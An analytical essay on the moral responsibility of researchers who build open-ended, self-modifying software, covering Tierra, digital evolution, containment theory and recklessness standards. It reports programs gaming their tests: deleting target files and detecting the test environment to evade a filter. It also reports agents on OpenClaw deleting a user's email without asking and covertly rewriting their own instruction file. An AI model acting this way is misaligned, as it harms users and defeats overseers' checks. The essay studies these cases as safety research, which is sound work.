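# The responsibility of researchers who build and release open-ended software that can surprise them

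## Open-ended and self-organising software: what it is and what its builders do with it

Open-ended software is designed to keep producing things its builders did not plan. The idea comes from biology. Evolution produced wings and eyes without anyone specifying them, and researchers have tried for decades to start a similar process in computers, first with small programs that copied themselves and more recently with AI systems that rewrite parts of their own code. Researchers usually run these experiments to get unexpected results, which programmers of most other software would treat as defects and fix.

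Open-ended software makes the ordinary tests of responsibility hard to apply. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk of harm, and negligent if they fail to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Both tests depend on what someone could foresee. A researcher who builds a system in order to be surprised by it knows that something unforeseen will happen, but not what. Whether that is enough to make the researcher reckless depends on the kind of system and what the researcher did with it.

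### The basic terms

Self-organisation is order that arises from many local interactions without a central plan. Ants lay scent on the way back from food and follow the scent of other ants, and a trail forms although no ant has a map. The term describes only how a pattern forms, and the pattern need not be new. Ant trails look much the same every time, and the results of a self-organising program can also be quite predictable.

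Artificial life is the study of life-like processes by building them in software, robots or chemistry. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world and scored them on their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, but he got tall, stiff bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to cover more ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and about thirty others from the researchers involved.

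A digital organism is a program that copies itself with errors and so evolves inside a computer. Evolution needs only copying, variation and unequal success at reproducing, none of which requires DNA. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense when to turn but not where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to walk one step too far. But one run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end.

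An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) gives the example of a student who reads the papers of a research lab elsewhere. However many she has read, some later paper will surprise her more, but reading the earlier ones helps her predict the later ones. These two conditions can be stated formally as inequalities. A television showing static is not open-ended, because there is nothing in it to learn. *Hyperagents* (2026) defines open-endedness more loosely, as the continual invention of interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective. The student example shows more clearly that open-endedness is relative to an observer, and that a system may stop being open-ended for an observer who has worked it out.

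### Tierra's first run

The standard example is Tierra, which Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, began writing in late 1989. In the simulations of evolution Ray knew, the simulator kept a list of genes for each creature, altered the list, and copied the winners by rules the programmer had fixed. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, dismissed such systems as dead ends. He wanted programs that contained their own copying code, so that no outside rule would determine what counted as success.

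Before Ray wrote any of the system, he visited the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos. The journalist Steven Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that they told him it would take years, and that mutations would stop the system because altering a computer instruction at random almost certainly breaks the program. Ray believed them but wanted to try anyway, if only to learn why it would not work.

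He dealt with brittleness by designing a more forgiving machine language with only 32 instructions. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern of ones and zeros instead of a numerical address, and the system searched the surrounding memory for the nearest complementary pattern. The organisms ran on a virtual computer, a program inside a real one, and this also kept them from spreading to other machines.

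The organisms lived in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which he had written to test the simulator and which did nothing but copy itself. The ancestor found its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, claimed a free block of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and then released the copy as an organism with its own processor. Each organism could write only to its own memory, but it could read and execute the code of any other.

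Once the soup was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began removing organisms from the top of a queue. Newborn organisms joined at the bottom and moved up as others died, but those whose instructions produced errors moved up faster and so died sooner.

Variation had three sources:

- At a low background rate the system flipped random bits anywhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed.
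- It flipped bits during copying more often, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.
- It sometimes executed an instruction wrongly, so that an instruction to add one would occasionally add two, or nothing.

Ray started the first run on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom, and watched a bar chart of the population by size. For a while the soup contained only copies of the ancestor. Then a strain of 79 instructions appeared and overtook them, which was already more evolution than he had expected. Later a bar began to grow for organisms of 45 instructions, although Ray had thought a program needed something over sixty to copy itself.

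His paper describes how a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turns the copying marker into an end marker. A program with that error finds its "end" halfway through its own code, computes its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those into its offspring. The offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. When it calls for one, though, the search for the matching pattern continues into neighbouring memory, and if a complete organism lies within range, that organism's routine copies the parasite. The parasites did their hosts no direct harm, but they were shorter and so reproduced faster. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could not find a copying routine and produced errors, the reaper removed them, and the hosts recovered.

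Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by parasites that got round the resistance. According to Levy, the whole arms race took place within ten minutes. Ray later tested the strains in isolation. He placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant 79-instruction organisms, and it multiplied a little and died out, but with the ancestor the same parasite settled into a lasting cycle. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite, in which seven instructions "of unknown origin" had replaced one, could persist against the resistant strain. Fourteen other variants of the same length could not invade. Levy attributes the resistance to extra code that made hosts longer, but the resistant strain in Ray's tests was one instruction shorter than the ancestor, so the two accounts may concern different strains.

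In longer runs, some organisms of 80 instructions evolved a way to exploit parasites. When a parasite borrowed their copying routine, it never got control back, and its processor time went into copying the host. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction. The next organisms to evolve had 61 instructions and could reproduce only beside others like themselves. They were followed by organisms of 27 instructions that sat between two such neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

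Ray programmed no parasites into Tierra, but he designed the rule that let one program execute another's code, and he chose the language because it tolerated mutation. Levy quotes him as saying that the result was what he had wanted "in my wildest dreams". He had hoped for this general kind of result but did not foresee its speed or the particular forms it took, a distinction that matters when judging blame. Tierra's open-endedness is also doubtful. In Ray's longest runs with no bias towards large or small organisms, the organisms' sizes jumped from around 80 to between 400 and 800, and he had not seen them move to a substantially different range after that.

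### From evolving programs to agents that edit themselves

Tierra's organisms did no useful work, but most digital evolution has an engineering purpose. In those cases the researcher supplies a fitness function, a score that determines which candidates reproduce. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs, evolves changes to the code and favours the versions that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order.

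Most random changes to code fail, and in open-ended work most novel results are also uninteresting. Language models help with both problems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers moved from purely evolutionary methods to systems in which a language model generates, judges and refines the candidates, because the model has learned a good deal from its training data about what people find meaningful.

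Core War is a game in which short assembly programs fight for control of a simulated computer, each trying to make the others crash. In 1991 Ray mentioned such programs, together with viruses and worms, as things that could copy themselves but, fortunately, could not evolve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve them. Each new program had to compete against all its predecessors, and over successive rounds the programs became more robust in general. Independent runs also converged on similar behaviour, so an evolving system can surprise in its details and still be fairly regular overall. Ray's remark is still true in a narrow sense, because the variation comes from a language model outside the game and not from the programs' own copying.

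The next step is to have the model modify the software around it. An AI agent consists of a language model and the prompts, tools and ordinary code that let it carry out a task over many steps. In a self-modifying agent, the model proposes changes to those prompts, tools and code. The changed agent attempts a set of test problems, and the system keeps the change if the score goes up. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes this as an established line of work, and a survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), traces several versions of it. Gödel Agent alters its own code while it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents and branches from them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search with a measure defined over a whole line of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

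Coding agents in particular attract researchers because of a loop that *Hyperagents* explains. The test and self-modification both consist of coding, so an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at improving itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent improve itself in this way.

The changes are better informed than in Tierra, because a model trained on human code proposes them, whereas Tierra flipped bits at random. Selection is often narrower, though, because a typical self-modifying agent is scored on a benchmark, while nobody scored Ray's organisms. An agent that rewrites itself is not necessarily open-ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when researchers loosen the objective, it becomes harder to keep the process improving instead of degenerating.

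### Why the builders want surprise

Ray would count a system as living only if it could copy itself and evolve structures that its creator had not designed in or thought of beforehand. By that standard, a run that produces exactly what the programmer specified has failed. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine, he said that if you define a gene for offence and a gene for defence in advance, "you only get back what you set up."

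Researchers also build open-ended software for practical reasons. Ray (1995) proposed using synthetic life to study and teach evolution, and to design and optimise programs, since evolved code may do a job in a way no programmer would try. Some of his organisms became almost six times as efficient at reproducing as their ancestor. Another reason is that a search with a fixed target can miss things that lie off the direct route. Kenneth Stanley discovered this on Picbreeder, a site where users breed images by choosing which ones reproduce. He was working from a picture of an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few generations later he had a car. He probably wouldn't have started from an alien face if he had been trying to breed a car. The experience led him to novelty search, a method that rewards results only for being different.

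The drawback is that the designer controls the results only indirectly. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and conditions but does not choose the products. The comparison is fair, and it counts against the excuse that the designer could not predict what the software would do. Regulators cannot predict what each firm will do, but we still expect them to consider what their rules make profitable.

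Builders do not welcome every surprise. The step counter delighted its researchers, but the empty list presumably did not. Both resulted from the same freedom, and researchers who give software that freedom cannot be sure that all its surprises will be welcome.

### What the builders do

Such work consists of at least five activities, and a person can do some of them without the others. People arguing about whether it is acceptable often treat it as a single activity.

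Building the system means writing its code. Code that nobody runs harms nobody directly, so any objection to building must be about what it leads to. The question is whether building the system creates a danger that care at later stages could not remove.

A researcher can run the system in isolation, as Ray did in his bedroom. This approach depends on containment, meaning the measures that keep an experimental system's effects inside the experiment. One common measure is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files, network and devices. The researcher has to ask whether the isolation is good enough for the worst thing the system might plausibly produce, and whether anyone would notice if the isolation failed.

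Builders also publish their results. A paper can give a method to people who will use it carelessly, but if the results go unpublished, other researchers may unknowingly repeat the same mistakes. Builders therefore need to consider what a paper would enable readers to do that they could not do before, and whether the gain in knowledge justifies it. Publishing results can also come close to publishing the code. Ray's 1991 paper, for example, printed the instruction set and the ancestor's full listing in its appendices.

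Once the code is published, strangers can run the experiment. By the autumn of 1992 there was a version of Tierra for personal computers, and its author could not supervise the people who ran it. It then matters which uses by others the author ought to anticipate, and whether the safeguards come with the program. Tierra's did, because the organisms' code could not run outside the virtual computer that the program simulated. A self-modifying agent, however, may depend on a sandbox that the next user can leave out.

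Live release means running an experimental system where it can affect people or machines outside the experiment. Some of those people will be bystanders who never agreed to take part. This raises the questions of what entitles the researcher to expose them, and whether the researcher can still stop the system and repair the damage. "Release" alone is a broader term for anything that makes a system available or active beyond the people who built it, including both a code archive that nobody has opened and a program already running on a public network.

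Sheth and colleagues show how easily developing software can be confused with deploying it. They ask for safety work before deployment in their title, before large-scale deployment in their abstract, and before further development in the sentence that states their position, which are quite different demands. One of their main examples is an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's real accounts. The agent reportedly began to delete a user's email after losing an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. This is good evidence about the risk of connecting such an agent to a real inbox, but much weaker evidence against building one or running one on a machine with no inbox attached. Sheth and colleagues could answer that development and deployment are linked in practice, because each step in development makes use outside a sandbox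 more likely. That may be true, but it is a further claim about how researchers and companies behave, and it needs its own evidence.

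## Unpredictability: what cannot be foreseen and what can

Builders of open-ended software cannot predict exactly what it will produce, but they usually know something about what it will do. They may know roughly what sort of behaviour to expect, or which files and machines the software can access, and they learn more as they watch it run. Whether a builder deserves blame for a bad result depends on which of these things the builder could have known.

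### Novelty and learnability

In the formal definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system S produces a sequence of outputs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be programs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer O uses the first t outputs to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far that prediction was from the actual output. E is the average over chance, which one could estimate by running many identical copies of the system.

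A system shows novelty if, for every t and every T later than t, there is some T′ later than T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

The t is the same on both sides, so this observer stopped learning after output t. For any output, some later output will be harder for the observer to predict, though not every later output has to be.

A system is learnable if, for every T and for all t and t′ with t < t′ < T,

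E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Now both sides have the same output but histories of different lengths, and an observer who has watched for longer predicts that output better. Sheth and colleagues adopt both conditions and write Mₜ for whatever the observer has learned by time t.

A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because once an observer has learned the odds for each dot, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because having watched the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

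Suppose an observer who has seen 100 outputs of a system has an average loss of 1.0 when predicting output 200 and 2.5 when predicting output 1,000. After the observer has seen 500 outputs, the loss on output 1,000 is 1.8. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened. On that scale, a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of about 37 per cent, 2.5 to about 8 per cent, and 1.8 to about 17 per cent.

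The rise from 1.0 to 2.5 is an instance of novelty and a reason to worry. Someone who studied the first 100 outputs, wrote a description of the system and then stopped would have a description that fits output 200 fairly well and output 1,000 badly. The fall from 2.5 to 1.8 is an instance of learnability and a reason to keep monitoring, since watching another 400 outputs roughly doubled the probability given to the right answer. It did not make output 1,000 as predictable as output 200 had been. (Three numbers can only illustrate the conditions, which concern every choice of t and T.)

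In practice, monitoring will improve predictions less steadily than this. Strict learnability requires the loss to fall with every additional output, but Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the probability of it not falling stays below a small number δ. Observers also have to remember earlier outputs. Someone reading increasingly advanced Wikipedia articles will learn less from the one on the chain rule if she has forgotten what a derivative is. And if a system's outputs become too complex for people to understand, the system stops being learnable for them. Watching it then doesn't improve their predictions, so the argument for monitoring no longer holds.

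The novelty condition concerns an endless sequence, but every experiment is finite. Google DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. The agent kept showing new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network limited what it could learn. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. Its builders may not know which abilities will appear next, but they have some idea of the limits on what it can learn.

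### How long a safety check lasts

If later outputs are harder to predict than earlier ones, a safety check carried out today may not cover them. Sheth and colleagues put this formally. Let h(A) be the harm that an output A does, which is zero or more. The estimated risk of a future output, number t′, is

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

This is the expected harm from output t′, given what the observer has learned by time t. The output passes the check if the estimate is at most a threshold ε. The check fails to last if, for some times t < t′ < t*, R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε, so the nearer output passes and the more distant one does not.

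Both risks in this formula are estimated at time t, so an observer who asked about the more distant output would see the problem immediately. The formula therefore describes a check that did not extend far enough ahead. It does not cover a worse failure, in which the observer looks ahead but wrongly estimates a low risk for the distant output because their model predicts it badly. Novelty is a reason to expect such mistakes, and only a new check, made after watching more of the run, could correct them.

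Novelty and learnability do not imply harm, though. A program that composed stranger and stranger tunes could satisfy both conditions forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that failures of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values, do not follow from novelty and learnability alone. An argument that unpredictable software is dangerous also needs a premise about what its outputs can do.

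Their clearest example of an expired check involves an OpenClaw agent. It reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. A reviewer who had read the file on the first day would have approved instructions that soon no longer described the agent. The agent's ability to write to the file was enough for this to happen, without any great novelty.

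Sheth and colleagues conclude that evaluation has to be continuous, and they suggest limiting how much successive outputs may differ so that reviewers can keep pace. A precaution that takes less work is to state what a check covers, for instance the first 10,000 outputs with the present tools and permissions, and to repeat the check when the run goes beyond that. This would not make the later outputs safe, but it would keep people from mistaking an old result for a current one.

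### Details, kind, reach and harm

Software can be unpredictable within limits that its builder knows, just as a card player cannot predict the order of a well-shuffled pack but knows that it will not contain a fifth king. When someone says that nobody could have foreseen a result, it helps to ask exactly which part of it was unforeseeable.

Researchers whose software surprises them may have failed to foresee its details, its kind of behaviour, its reach or the harm it did. Details are things like which instructions an evolved program would contain. With open-ended software, researchers are almost certain not to foresee these, and that failure rarely matters morally. A kind of behaviour might be programs exploiting one another or gaming their score. Reach means the files, machines and people that the software could affect. Harm depends on reach but also on what is there to be damaged. An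 agent that deletes every file it can find does little damage on an empty disk.

Lehman and colleagues report a surprise that was only partly unforeseeable. Researchers were evolving programs and scored each one by comparing its output with a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and its peers. The researchers could not have foreseen that particular program, but they could much more easily have anticipated that some program would exploit a weakness in the scoring, since evolution often does this. Anyone could also have found out beforehand what the programs were able to affect by checking whether they had permission to delete files.

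A builder can often find out what a program is able to affect without knowing what it will do. Ray knew that Tierra's parasites, whatever form they took, could not leave the virtual computer. Such knowledge depends on the program being properly isolated, and a sandbox may have an undiscovered flaw. Even so, it is easier to determine what a program can affect than to predict what will evolve in it.

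The excuse that nobody could have predicted what the software would reach also needs closer examination. If the builder never asked what the software could access or change, the surprise is due more to that omission than to the software's unpredictability.

### Results that only a run can give

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, offers a philosophical account of why the details are hard to predict even when the builder wrote every rule. Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step and looking at what happens. The external conditions include the starting state, anything that enters later, and any chance events.

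Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One can prove from these rules that a pattern of five living cells, called the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore know without running the program that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls such reasoning a short-cut derivation.

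Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, seems to allow no shortcut. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. People could find out whether it would grow forever only by running it, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and relies on the fact that nobody has found one.

Weak emergence still allows statistical prediction. Bedau asks whether a random starting grid will produce, within 100 steps, a glider that lasts at least twelve steps. For most grids, one has to run the program to find out. But by running many random grids, one can measure how often this happens, and it happens in most of them. A builder who knows that frequency cannot honestly claim to have had no idea that gliders would appear.

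*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that Bedau's notion of weak emergence concerns only what we can know, not what the world is like. This may matter to metaphysicians, but a limit on knowledge is enough for judging a builder.

In practice, the idea supports running the software in isolation first. If a program is closed and deterministic, an isolated run exactly predicts any later run from the same starting state. Bedau points out that open systems are different, because predicting them would require knowing in advance everything that will come in from outside. A program released on a public network receives inputs from strangers, which an isolated run cannot include.

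Language models can be unpredictable even when no strangers are involved. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues explain why some models give different answers to the same prompt even when users have fixed every setting that is supposed to control randomness. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Large models spread their sums across many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The tiny discrepancies can then grow as they pass through the layers of the network. Deterministic methods exist, but they are usually slower, so developers accept the variation. Karelin and colleagues also suggest that the variation may contribute to the models' abilities, but their evidence is mostly that the two have appeared together. Because a self-modifying agent built on such a model may act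 differently each time it runs, several safe rehearsals are better evidence of how it behaves than one.

### What undecidability proves

A stronger argument appeals to computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that no procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish.

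For any program T and any input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out some action that harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so a perfect harm-checker could decide whether T halts, for any T and I. No procedure can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

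This theorem rules out a procedure that answers correctly in every case, but leaves open how many cases a more limited procedure could handle. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting theorem does not exclude an algorithm that gives the answer for some inputs. For example, we can tell that a program halts if all it does is print one word. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down, but we know that the R pentomino does.

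Alfonseca and colleagues use another example to show how hard such questions are in practice. A busy beaver is the simple abstract machine of a given size that writes the most marks before halting. The best machine then known with five working states took 47,176,870 steps, and researchers could not rule out that another did better. The record for six states was more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, so a tiny program can run longer than any test. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the five-state machine was the best, which shows that people can settle a particular case even though the general problem is undecidable.

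The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A cautious researcher can accept a weaker standard. The proof does not exclude a rule that blocks every program not shown to be safe, though such a rule will block many harmless ones. A time limit also helps. Whether a program will ever halt may be undecidable, but a researcher can find out whether it halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

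The proof assumes that running T is harmless in itself, because an abstract computer has no contact with the outside world, and that the harm comes from a separate action available to the program. If the program cannot take that action, the construction fails. The theorem is therefore poor support for the claim that isolating a program is impossible. It supports the narrower claim that no inspector can sort all harmful programs from all harmless ones once the programs can take harmful actions.

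Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers do prove the safety of restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with problems like epidemics. Restricting it would remove the reason for building it. This is a fair point about superintelligence, but it applies much less to digital organisms on a virtual computer, which can be scientifically useful without any sensors.

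Karelin and colleagues cite work suggesting that undecidability may be necessary for open-endedness. If so, a builder who wants an open-ended system could not choose a fully predictable one. What the system will eventually produce would be undecidable, but the builder could still know that whatever it produces has no network connection.

### What experiments have found

Theory does not settle how often evolving software surprises its builders, or in which respects. Lehman and colleagues give many examples but no rate, because they asked researchers for surprising stories and so did not collect unsurprising ones.

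In one of the stories, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in an isolated test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. He randomised the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along whole lines of descent during the run.

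The filter removed fast-reproducing organisms that looked fast in the test and left those that didn't. The organisms did not intend to deceive anyone. Any builder who selects on the result of a safety test risks the same outcome, and after a published case like this one, builders can foresee this kind of failure even if they can't predict the particular trick that will defeat the test.

Self-replication can also appear where nobody programmed it. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a minimal language whose instructions could copy and overwrite code. The system repeatedly joined two programs, ran the combined code, which could rewrite itself, and then separated them. It had no score that rewarded copying. In about 40 per cent of runs, self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds, and they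 could arise even without random mutation. The researchers saw no self-replicating programs in another very simple language they tested.

Ray wrote the ancestor that started Tierra by hand, so he knew that something in the soup could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that replicators can also arise in a soup without a handwritten ancestor, and they reported roughly how often this happens. A researcher who repeats their experiment still cannot predict which replicator will appear, or whether a given run will produce one, but the published results make it foreseeable that one might.

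Other researchers have measured the role of chance by running evolution more than once. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in a thought experiment that if the history of life were replayed, human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Researchers can run a real version with bacteria, which they can freeze and later revive. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* started from the same ancestor, and after about 31,500 generations one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. They found no citrate users among trillions of cells descended from the ancestor or from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. An earlier mutation had apparently made the new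 ability possible, although nothing would have marked it as important at the time.

A change may have no visible effect and still alter what can happen thousands of steps later, so someone monitoring the system could miss its importance.

Experiments with software show more regularity. Wagenaar and Adami (2004) evolved copies of populations of digital organisms and moved them to new environments. Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was very different from the old one, and the population's history had more influence when the two were similar. Bedau reports experiments in which simulated agents gathered resources and each agent carried a gene for its own mutation rate. He and his colleagues predicted that evolution would push the rates down to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the range where earlier experiments had found a balance between keeping useful traits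 and trying new ones. In a typical run the rates reached this range after about 40,000 steps. When the researchers scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes in the middle of a run, the mutation rates regularly shot up and later came back down. The direction of the change was predictable, although nobody could have predicted which agents would survive.

The 2026 experiments with Core War programs also suggest regularity, since independent runs converged on similar behaviour. But these systems were left to themselves, and a hostile person may bring out different behaviour. Researchers built copies of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and others who looked for ways to beat the copies found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. As Hughes and colleagues note, novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system has explored the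 whole of a problem. Someone who had watched all the self-play could have learned a great deal about Go and still missed the weakness.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring predictability by running an open-ended search for a fixed time, making copies of it, continuing each copy with different random numbers, and seeing how far the copies diverge. They noted in 2020 that existing studies of chance in digital evolution had not addressed safety or used recent open-ended algorithms. For a self-modifying agent, one could record which files each copy changed and what permissions it sought, as well as its score. If twenty copies wrote twenty different programs but none tried to leave its working folder, the builder would learn something about the limits of the agent's behavior, even without being able to predict which program it would write. The builder would still learn little about an event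 that happens once in a thousand runs, and an agent released to a thousand users will soon have run that many times.

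## Recklessness: the argument against building, premise by premise

Critics of open-ended software accuse its builders of recklessness, in the ordinary sense of taking chances with other people's safety, and rarely of intending harm. Criminal lawyers have had to define recklessness precisely, because a defendant's guilt can depend on it.

### Recklessness and negligence in the Model Penal Code

Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, a person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that some element of an offence, such as damage to property, exists or will result from what they do. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person acts negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk and failing to notice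 it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. In both cases, whether the deviation is gross depends partly on the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about.

The two definitions differ mainly in whether the person is aware of the risk. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states*, explicitly requires a reckless person to be "aware of" the risk as well as disregard it. The difference can decide a case because, when a law defines an offence without naming a state of mind, recklessness is enough for guilt under the Code and negligence is not.

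A person can take a large risk without being reckless. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, but who reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, written for a statute that follows the Code, quotes this example and the drafters' 1955 admission that they could list what a jury should weigh, but that any rule for the result would beg the question. The jury itself has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

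The argument against building open-ended software is a moral charge based on this standard. The charge can apply even if nobody has been hurt, just as someone who speeds past a school is reckless whether or not a child steps out.

### The argument

1. Builders cannot predict what an open-ended system will do.
2. Some of the things it might do would seriously harm outsiders.
3. Builders know this.
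4. The benefits do not justify the risk, or there is a safer way to get them.

Therefore, building such a system is reckless.

The argument as stated has a gap, because recklessness requires a substantial risk, not just the possibility of serious harm, which almost anything carries. Not knowing how likely a harm is does not make it likely. Whether a chance of harm is substantial depends on how severe the harm would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting down a hospital is substantial, even though the same chance of losing an afternoon's work is trivial. The second premise therefore has to mean that the chance of serious harm is too high for harm that severe.

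### Unpredictability

Builders can object that they are less ignorant than the first premise implies, since they can often foresee the kind of behaviour and find out what the software can affect. Sheth and colleagues reply that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended, so greater care would not remove it. They contrast such systems with traditional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a fixed reward. Anyone who knows the reward has some basis for predicting the program, because it is more likely to behave in ways that earn a high reward. Open-ended systems have no fixed reward, and some designers deliberately reward results for being different.

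Open-ended search is harder to predict than search with a fixed score, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. GenProg had a fixed score and still produced the sorting program that always returned an empty list. The researchers knew that the winning program would score well, but not how. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the results of open-ended search may be so remote from its starting conditions that nobody can trace the effect of a small change, but they think the search may have higher-level regularities that researchers could learn to exploit.

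Even if the premise is true, the argument still needs some reason to think that harm is likely enough to worry about. Unpredictability matters here because it prevents the builder from ruling out harm, but it is not a fault in itself. A drunk driver is reckless although the danger is predictable, and a builder who could predict which hospital the software would shut down would be more to blame for running it than one who could not.

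The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote a program called Eurisko around 1980 to discover new rules of thumb for solving problems, including rules for finding better rules. In 2009 a member of the online forum LessWrong proposed rebuilding it in a post titled *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, because nobody seemed to have reproduced Lenat's results. One commenter opposed the idea and was "glad the source code isn't published". The commenter thought that any self-modifying program even slightly more impressive than those before it had a "noticeable subjective probability" of going badly wrong. The commenter expected a series of such programs to end in disaster one day, but did not know how many programs that would take.

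This is an objection to building the program at all, not just to connecting it to a network. Because it rests on how little anyone knew, it gives no way to tell dangerous programs from harmless ones, and it applies equally to every program that improves a little on the last. Others on the forum thought that Eurisko's improvements to itself had been trivial and that its real success had come in a war game whose rules Lenat had fully specified. If they were right, rebuilding Eurisko would have carried little risk and would have answered a factual question about what it could do. Their reply does not resolve the worry about Eurisko's distant successors, though, and the commenter had no way to estimate when that worry would become serious.

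### Harm to outsiders

The best-known case for giving up a technology because it might harm everyone else comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would enable small groups to cause destruction on a similar scale with the newer technologies.

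Joy did not extend this argument to software, although he had worked on computer networks for 25 years. He wrote that replication in a computer network could be a nuisance but would at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He feared self-replication in the physical world. Anyone who cites him against digital organisms therefore goes further than he did.

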